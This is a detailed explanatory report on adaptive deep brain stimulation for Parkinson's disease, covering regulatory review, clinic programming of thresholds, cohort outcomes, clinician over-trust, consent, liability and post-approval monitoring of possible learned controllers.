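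A company can now improve its sensor without taking the whole system back through review, and patients can combine products from different makers. The controller that received the first class II authorisation was still tested in a six-month randomized trial of 168 people. The share of time that patients' glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the controller and stayed at 59% in the control group.

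Even with the lower regulatory class, pumps, sensors and supplies are still expensive, and many people depend on insurance to afford them. Patients who thought commercial products were improving too slowly built their own controllers from open-source software under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". When the non-profit Tidepool submitted one of these controllers to the FDA as a regular product, clearance took about two years.

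In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly. This drained the insulin pump's battery until delivery stopped, and the FDA counted 224 reported injuries. The controller's dosing rule was not at fault, so testing the rule alone would have missed the problem.

DBS could not easily follow the same route. A laboratory can check a glucose sensor against a blood sample, but reviewers have no reference measurement for checking whether a beta reading is right for a patient. The DBS lead senses and stimulates through the same few contacts, so an engineer can't assess the sensor separately from the stimulator. Replacing a faulty implant also takes surgery, whereas a patient can replace a faulty pump in a day.

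The software layer could be separated more easily. If one maker's safety layer had a published interface and a verified set of limits, the FDA could review new controllers on top of it without repeating the hardware evidence. S478 worked this way in practice, although one company owned every part.

### Stricter or lighter review

The FDA approved adaptive DBS in S478 without a concurrent control group on continuous stimulation. This was tolerable because reviewers could read the whole rule and patients could switch adaptive DBS off. The argument for stricter review of learned controllers is that reviewers cannot read the whole rule, and switching the controller off only helps patients who notice a problem. Someone who slows down gradually over three months may blame the disease. A software update can also bring the same defect to every patient at once, as the Tandem recall showed.

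Those who want lighter review point out that delay can also cause harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The letter concerns generative AI, and the Chamber represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but the point applies to implants. If a controller's decoder gets worse as leads age, a slow review of the retrained version leaves patients with the degraded one in the meantime.

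A DBS patient whose controller has deteriorated can return to continuous stimulation during the review, which limits the harm of waiting. Continuous stimulation already worked well for most people in ADAPT-PD. While waiting, the patient loses the benefit of adaptive control, which nobody has yet measured for a learned controller. The loss would be larger for a patient who does badly on continuous stimulation.

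The safety layer caps the stimulation amplitude whichever version of the controller is running, so retraining that leaves the layer unchanged adds little risk of overstimulation, and review under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is enough. Because the layer can't prevent under-treatment or show that the controller helps, the first approval should require a randomized, blinded comparison with both continuous stimulation and a well-tuned threshold rule.

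Such a trial would need hundreds of patients, so a small company might not be able to pay for it, and some useful controllers might never reach the market. But patients would lose less than patients with a disease that has no alternative treatment, because they could still use the threshold rules the FDA has already approved.

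## Programming and supervising the device in the clinic

People who use the approved threshold rules depend on a clinic to set up the device and keep it working. The clinics' workload could grow quickly, because about 40,000 people worldwide already had compatible implants when US clinics began switching the feature on, according to UCHealth's *Patient pioneers an innovative adaptive brain stimulation device for Parkinson’s*. Medtronic (2026) announced a Canadian licence in May.

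### Choosing patients

Specialists disagree about who needs adaptive stimulation. In Scientific American's *New Form of Parkinson’s Treatment Uses Real-Time Deep-Brain Stimulation*, Helen Bronte-Stewart, who led ADAPT-PD, calls it suitable for anyone with Parkinson's disease. Michael Okun, a neurologist who did not take part in the trial, expects many people will not need it. In Cleveland Clinic's *Trial*, Michal Gostkowski, who ran the trial at one hospital, describes it as "just another tool".

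Clinics that offer adaptive deep brain stimulation have mostly reserved it for patients who still have problems after careful tuning of continuous stimulation. At an Amsterdam hospital described in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease in Routine Clinical Care* (Keulen, de Neeling and colleagues, 2025), patients qualify if they still have daily periods of poor symptom control, or side effects from drugs or stimulation, after this tuning.

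The April 2026 review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* prioritizes a stable signal over symptom type. It advises waiting at least a month after surgery and keeping patients without a reliable signal on continuous stimulation. A month may be too short, since beta power can take up to three months to recover.

### Setting thresholds and limits

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, give the most detailed account of the work. They programmed eight patients in Berlin on Medtronic's commercial dual-threshold mode, in these steps:

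1. At a preparation visit, the clinician picks a stimulation contact that allows recording, finds a beta peak and selects a 5 Hz band around it.
2. The patient goes home on continuous stimulation for two weeks while the implant stores ten-minute averages of beta power.
3. At the set-up visit, the clinician sets the thresholds from that log, and the amplitude limits from the lowest effective and highest tolerable amplitudes.
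4. Follow-up visits continue until the amplitude follows beta without sticking at either limit, and the patient has no severe symptoms of too much or too little stimulation.

The Berlin team set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of daytime beta. The 2026 review describes setting them a fifth of the way in from the bottom and top of the signal's range. Suppose a patient's beta runs from 100 to 600 units, and the middle half of the daytime readings lies between 180 and 340. The percentile method gives thresholds of 180 and 340, while the range method gives 200 and 500. At a reading of 400, the device would raise the amplitude with the first pair and leave it unchanged with the second.

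Neither method refers to symptoms. In the recordings used to set it, the upper percentile threshold lies below a quarter of the daytime readings, whether the patient was slow for one hour or for ten. The clinician therefore treats these numbers as a starting point and corrects them from the log and the patient's report. Busch and colleagues describe the usual corrections:

| What the clinician sees | Likely problem | Correction |
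|---|---|---|
| Amplitude stays at its lower limit | Beta rarely reaches the upper threshold | Lower the upper threshold |
| Amplitude stays at its upper limit | Beta rarely drops below the lower threshold | Raise the lower threshold |
| Amplitude varies, but symptoms return when it is low | Lower limit is too weak | Raise the lower limit (in one patient, from 2.2 to 2.4 mA) |
| Amplitude rises when the patient walks or has involuntary movements | Movement artefact | Record from the other side, reduce the upper limit, or make the device wait longer before responding |
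| Thresholds suit some days and not others | Beta drifts over several days | Adjust repeatedly |

Medication also affects the stimulation limits. The team normally tests the upper limit off medication and the lower limit on it. In four of the eight patients, this gave a lower limit that was too weak while the thresholds still tracked beta poorly. For such patients, the team recommends finding the minimum effective amplitude off medication.

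### The eight Berlin patients

Three of 16 hemispheres had no visible beta peak while patients were on medication, and in four patients the signal from one side of the brain ended up controlling stimulation on both sides. At the first follow-up visit, the stimulation amplitude was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 hemispheres. For one patient, the team had set thresholds from a short recording in the clinic, but these were too high for home use, and the amplitude stayed at its minimum there. Final upper thresholds ranged from 225 to 3,160 units, so a clinician can't reuse one patient's threshold for another.

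Patients needed an average of 7.8 visits (range 4 to 13). Seven completed the programming, and six were still on adaptive stimulation more than four months later. One stopped midway because he had only minor complaints on continuous stimulation and found the visits too burdensome. Another returned to continuous stimulation because adaptive stimulation had not helped his walking, although he had rated his well-being and movement higher on adaptive stimulation.

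A phone app prompted the patients to report their symptoms six times a day. Average well-being rose significantly, from 5.9 to 6.7 on a nine-point scale. Movement improved slightly but not significantly. Tremor and involuntary movements did not change on average, but involuntary movements became significantly worse in two patients and better in one.

Patients knew which mode they were on, and all of them had continuous stimulation before adaptive stimulation. Clinicians had also just changed the continuous settings in 7 of 16 hemispheres to make recording possible, so some patients may have compared adaptive stimulation with a continuous setting worse than their usual one. For these reasons, the study is more useful as a record of problems during programming than as evidence of benefit.

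### Uptake, time and returns to continuous stimulation

*Adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson disease* (Florin and Kühn, 2026) describes adaptive stimulation as part of routine practice, but no national count of its users appears to exist. The largest group on record is in Japan, where the feature first went on sale. *Real-world Programming and Sensing from Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Oyama, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians had switched 62 of 105 registry patients to adaptive stimulation by July 2023. The share was 66% among newly implanted patients and 32% among those with a replacement device. The typical lower limit rose from 1.6 mA at the first programming to 2.0 mA at the latest, which fits the Berlin finding that clinicians often start too low.

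Two other groups report how many patients stay on adaptive stimulation. Emura, Tani and colleagues followed 19 patients in Osaka for a year (*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Benefits*, 2025). *Chronic Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports on ADAPT-START, in which one centre offered adaptive stimulation to 20 consecutive patients in early 2025.

| Group | Started adaptive | Still on it or being adjusted | Returned to continuous | Follow-up |
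|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin (Busch and colleagues) | 8 | 6 | 2 | Over 4 months |
| Osaka (Emura and colleagues) | 19 | 16, plus 3 who used either mode as needed | 0 | 12 months |
| ADAPT-START | 9 | 5 long term, 3 being adjusted | 1 | 3 to 6 months |
| Amsterdam (Keulen and colleagues) | 6 | 5, most still being adjusted | 1 | Under 3 months |

Only 4 of these 42 patients went back to continuous stimulation altogether, but the clinics had already screened out many people. In ADAPT-START, 11 of the 20 patients were ineligible or had to wait, mainly because of artefacts, a missing peak or settings that the adaptive mode does not support. By July 2025, a quarter of the people offered adaptive stimulation were using it long term.

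Figures on programming time are scarcer. If each visit took an hour and patients needed as many visits as in Berlin, a clinic that moved 50 patients to adaptive stimulation would spend about 390 hours on the visits. Engineers from the manufacturer helped with the first sessions in Berlin, so a clinic working alone might need longer. The April 2026 review found no large trial that compared the time or cost of adaptive and continuous stimulation.

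Remote visits could spare patients some travel. In *Remote programming versus standard in-person programming following deep brain stimulation*, a randomized trial that analyzed 41 patients, motor scores improved by 25 points with remote programming and 22 with clinic visits. The difference was not significant, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. *Influence of Online Sessions via a Deep Brain Stimulation Device* (2026) found that online sessions saved 16 patients an average of 280 minutes per visit. Both studies concern DBS programming in general, so how well a clinician could correct adaptive thresholds remotely remains uncertain.

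### When the device misses the signal

The patient who writes Tomorrow Edition had publicly advocated adaptive stimulation before his own device began dropping to its lower limit. In his September 2026 account, he describes slower movement, slurred speech, more freezing and a few falls over several weeks. He could not adjust the adaptive settings himself, and every small change required an appointment. He switched back to continuous stimulation, which he found easy.

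He blames a beta signal too weak for the device to pick up. That is plausible, but he published no logs, and thresholds set too high would produce the same pattern, as they did in Berlin. His symptoms could also have worsened for other reasons. One person's report can't show how often this happens.

Clinics appear to get no alert when the amplitude stays at its lower limit. The implant already stores its amplitude every ten minutes, so software could count the waking hours spent at that limit and notify the clinic when the count rises. The alert would need to compare each patient with their own record, because long spells at one amplitude are normal. Six months into the Osaka study, the typical patient spent 58% of the time at a single amplitude. In the Berlin group, such an alert could have revealed stuck amplitudes before the follow-up visit.

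There is also a good case for giving patients more control, within bounds. A clinic could test two lower limits, say 2.0 and 2.4 mA, and let the patient choose between them on the handset while the upper limit stays fixed. This would have given the blogger a remedy on the first bad day. However, manual changes make the log harder to interpret, so Busch and colleagues ask patients to avoid them while the clinic collects data for the thresholds. The device should therefore record each change and its time.

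### Over-trust and lost skill

Adaptive stimulation changes the clinician's job from setting the dose to checking the device that sets it. The FDA names four problems that can follow when users move from an active to a passive role. The last two columns apply these problems to DBS and suggest tests.

| Problem | FDA's meaning | Example in a DBS clinic | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Believing automated information without verifying it | A clinician accepts "beta on target" although the patient is shuffling | Show clinicians some summaries that are wrong |
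| Complacency | Monitoring less often or less carefully because errors seem unlikely | Log reviews lapse after a quiet year | Place faults late in a long series of normal logs |
| Loss of situational awareness | Knowing less about the state of the patient or the device | Nobody notices that the device has been in fallback mode for a week | Interrupt a session and ask for the current mode, amplitude and last change |
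| Skill degradation | Losing the ability to make and carry out decisions that the machine now makes | A clinician can no longer tune continuous stimulation well | Ask clinicians to tune a simulated patient by hand, and repeat a year later |

The agency recommends that makers go through each step of using the device and list the harm each error could cause. Makers should consider who will operate the device, what training they have and how closely anyone will supervise the patient. The interface should show the current mode and any switch between modes.

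Automation bias is fairly easy to measure. Suppose 30 clinicians each review 20 patients' logs, four of which show under-treatment. Half the clinicians also see a summary stating that the controller is working normally. If the group without the summary finds 48 of its 60 cases of under-treatment and the group with it finds 33, the summary has cut detection from 80% to 55%. The maker should then change or remove the summary.

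A test with 15 users has a 21% chance of missing a mistake that one user in ten makes, so observation has to continue in the clinical trials.

Lost skill matters a lot for DBS because the fallback mode is continuous stimulation at a level a clinician set by hand. That level also goes out of date. In Osaka, the typical amplitude rose from 2.15 mA on continuous stimulation to 2.42 mA after a year on adaptive stimulation, so a patient whose device fell back to the old setting could have been under-treated. Clinics should retest the fallback setting at least once a year.

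### What a clinician needs to know about a learned controller

A clinician can trace a threshold rule's decisions in the log, but usually not a neural network's. Lu and Miao call this "black box" problem a concern in clinical settings and recommend methods that explain a model's decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review from November 2026, calls for "interpretable failure modes", a more modest and probably more useful goal. A clinician can supervise a controller without understanding its weights, provided they know when it tends to fail and what failure looks like.

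Before switching it on, the clinician needs to know:

- how many patients the maker trained and tested it on, with their implant targets, drug states and main symptoms
- how it performed in patients like this one, including the worst results as well as the average
- which signals it uses, and which conditions are known to mislead it
- whether it is locked, and how the clinic will learn of a new version

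During use, the clinician should check the log for times when a safety limit changed the dose. If the dose requested by the controller often exceeds the maximum, the controller may be estimating the patient's state incorrectly, even though the safety layer keeps the delivered dose acceptable.

Better logs help only if clinicians use them. Pal, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson’s disease in India*, surveyed 50 clinicians at 37 centres. Of the 40 who said which recording features influenced their programming, 34 named a short recording survey done in the clinic, and only 11 named the long home record that the Berlin team used for its thresholds. Of 42 users of the recording software, 17 found its threshold feature useful for spotting over- or under-treatment, 13 found it occasionally useful, 9 did not find it useful, and 3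 had never heard of it.

In the same survey, 45 of the 50 respondents intended to use adaptive DBS. Twenty-four said it would definitely improve outcomes, and 22 said it might. The researchers chose experienced programmers, who may be more enthusiastic about new technology than their colleagues. Forty of the respondents set aside 90 minutes or less to program a patient with two leads, so their clinics probably won't keep up a supervision routine that needs an extra hour of log review.

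### Consent and responsibility

Many future users consented to an implant years before anyone offered them adaptive stimulation. A clinic can turn adaptive stimulation on without surgery and turn it off again, which lowers the stakes of agreeing to it. But the patient is also agreeing to let a device change their brain stimulation unsupervised. The 2026 review lists several ethical concerns, including possible effects on mood, thinking, autonomy and sense of identity, privacy and ownership of the recordings, and the difficulty of fully informed consent while nobody can predict who will benefit.

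A useful conversation would include figures, such as how many visits the Berlin patients needed and how many of them had worse involuntary movements. For a learned controller, the patient should also hear that it may act in ways the clinic can't explain and that its software may change. Clinicians should talk to the patient again about any significant update. If a patient has dementia, a carer needs to know how to recognise under-treatment and switch the device to continuous stimulation.

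According to the review, about 45% of ADAPT-PD patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer good hours in their symptom diaries. They may have valued something the diary did not measure, such as steadier symptoms, or they may have expected the new mode to be better. A clinician should tell the patient about the lost hours and then respect the patient's choice.

Patients' views on supervision are less well documented. In an earlier survey of 132 people with DBS, cited in the study of online sessions, 62% of long-term patients preferred online visits. There appears to be no survey on whether patients would accept a learned controller.

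Because no learned controller is on the market, no legal case has tested who is responsible for a bad automatic decision. Suppose a patient falls while using the hypothetical controller, which has limits of 2.0 and 3.0 mA. If the clinician had instead set the upper limit at 5 mA without testing that level, much of the responsibility would be theirs. If the controller had held the amplitude at 2.0 mA for weeks because retraining had introduced an error, responsibility would most naturally fall on the maker, since the clinician could not have inspected the network. If the device had sent the clinic an alert that nobody read, the clinic would share the blame.

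Supervising clinicians can be responsible only for output they had the information and time to correct. Makers therefore have a weak argument if they claim that a clinician who is "on the loop" but sees the log only every few months has accepted responsibility for the output. A contract or label that assigns alerts to the clinic should state how quickly staff must respond and who covers weekends.

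### Monitoring after approval

US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Patients and clinicians can also report problems voluntarily. These reports are useful for detecting sudden faults, such as stimulation that stops, but much less useful for detecting harms that the disease also causes, such as falls. They also don't include the total number of people using the device, so a rise in reports may mean only that more people are using it.

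The FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop systems check recalls and injury reports for any component already on the market. Makers should also watch for changes to parts supplied by other companies.

A registry like Japan's records how many patients use a device, so the maker can set limits that trigger a review. For example, if 1,000 patients use one version of a learned controller and about 10% normally return to continuous stimulation each year, the maker would expect about 100 returns a year and could set the limit above that.

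| Group | Expected returns in a year | Review if returns exceed | Returns if the rate doubles among pallidal patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 100 | 128 | 112 |
| 120 patients with pallidal leads | 12 | 22 | 24 |

Each limit is three standard deviations above the expected number. A problem confined to pallidal leads would not trigger a review of the whole group, but it would have a better-than-even chance of triggering a review of the subgroup. The plan should therefore list the subgroups in advance. It should also set similar limits for fallback events, unanswered alerts and time spent at the amplitude limits.

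If a review finds a dangerous fault, the maker may have to recall the software, but this need not involve surgery, even for an implant. The maker or clinic would first tell patients to use the handset to pause automatic control, then restore an earlier version or install a corrected one. Both steps depend on knowing which version each patient has and how to contact them, and on the fallback setting still being suitable.

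### Who would notice slow under-treatment

A slow loss of benefit could escape all of these checks. Here is an invented patient whose lead has slowly shifted:

| Monthly record | Month 3 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average beta reading (target 25) | 25 | 23 |
| Waking hours at the 2.0 mA limit | 20% | 65% |
| Fallback events | 0 | 0 |
| On-time from a two-week diary (hours a day) | 12.0 | 10.5 |

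Beta is still within 3 units of its target, and the device has recorded no fault. A clinician who sees the patient an hour after levodopa may find them moving well. The patient and their partner may blame the disease. The blogger noticed his decline within weeks, but he knew how the system worked and his symptoms changed quickly. Under current clinical practice, the patient or someone living with them is most likely to notice first, possibly months late.

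The diary is the measure most likely to reveal the loss, but one patient's diary is noisy. If daily on-time varies with a standard deviation of 2 hours, the difference between two fortnightly averages has a standard error of about 0.76 hours. The half-hour limit suggested earlier for the invented device would therefore flag about a quarter of patients whose treatment had not changed, and about 90% of those who had lost 1.5 hours a day. A half-hour loss is thus a sensible reason to look more closely, but not enough to justify abandoning adaptive control.

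The closer look could be two weeks on newly tuned continuous stimulation, with the same diary. Doing this every year for all patients would also update the fallback setting and keep clinicians in practice.

Only the maker will be able to detect some losses. If an update reduced every patient's on-time by half an hour a day, no single clinic could distinguish this from ordinary variation. With diaries from 200 patients before and after the update, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.05 hours, so the maker could easily detect a half-hour loss. The maker would still need diaries from patients on the old version over the same months to separate the effect of the update from the progress of the disease.
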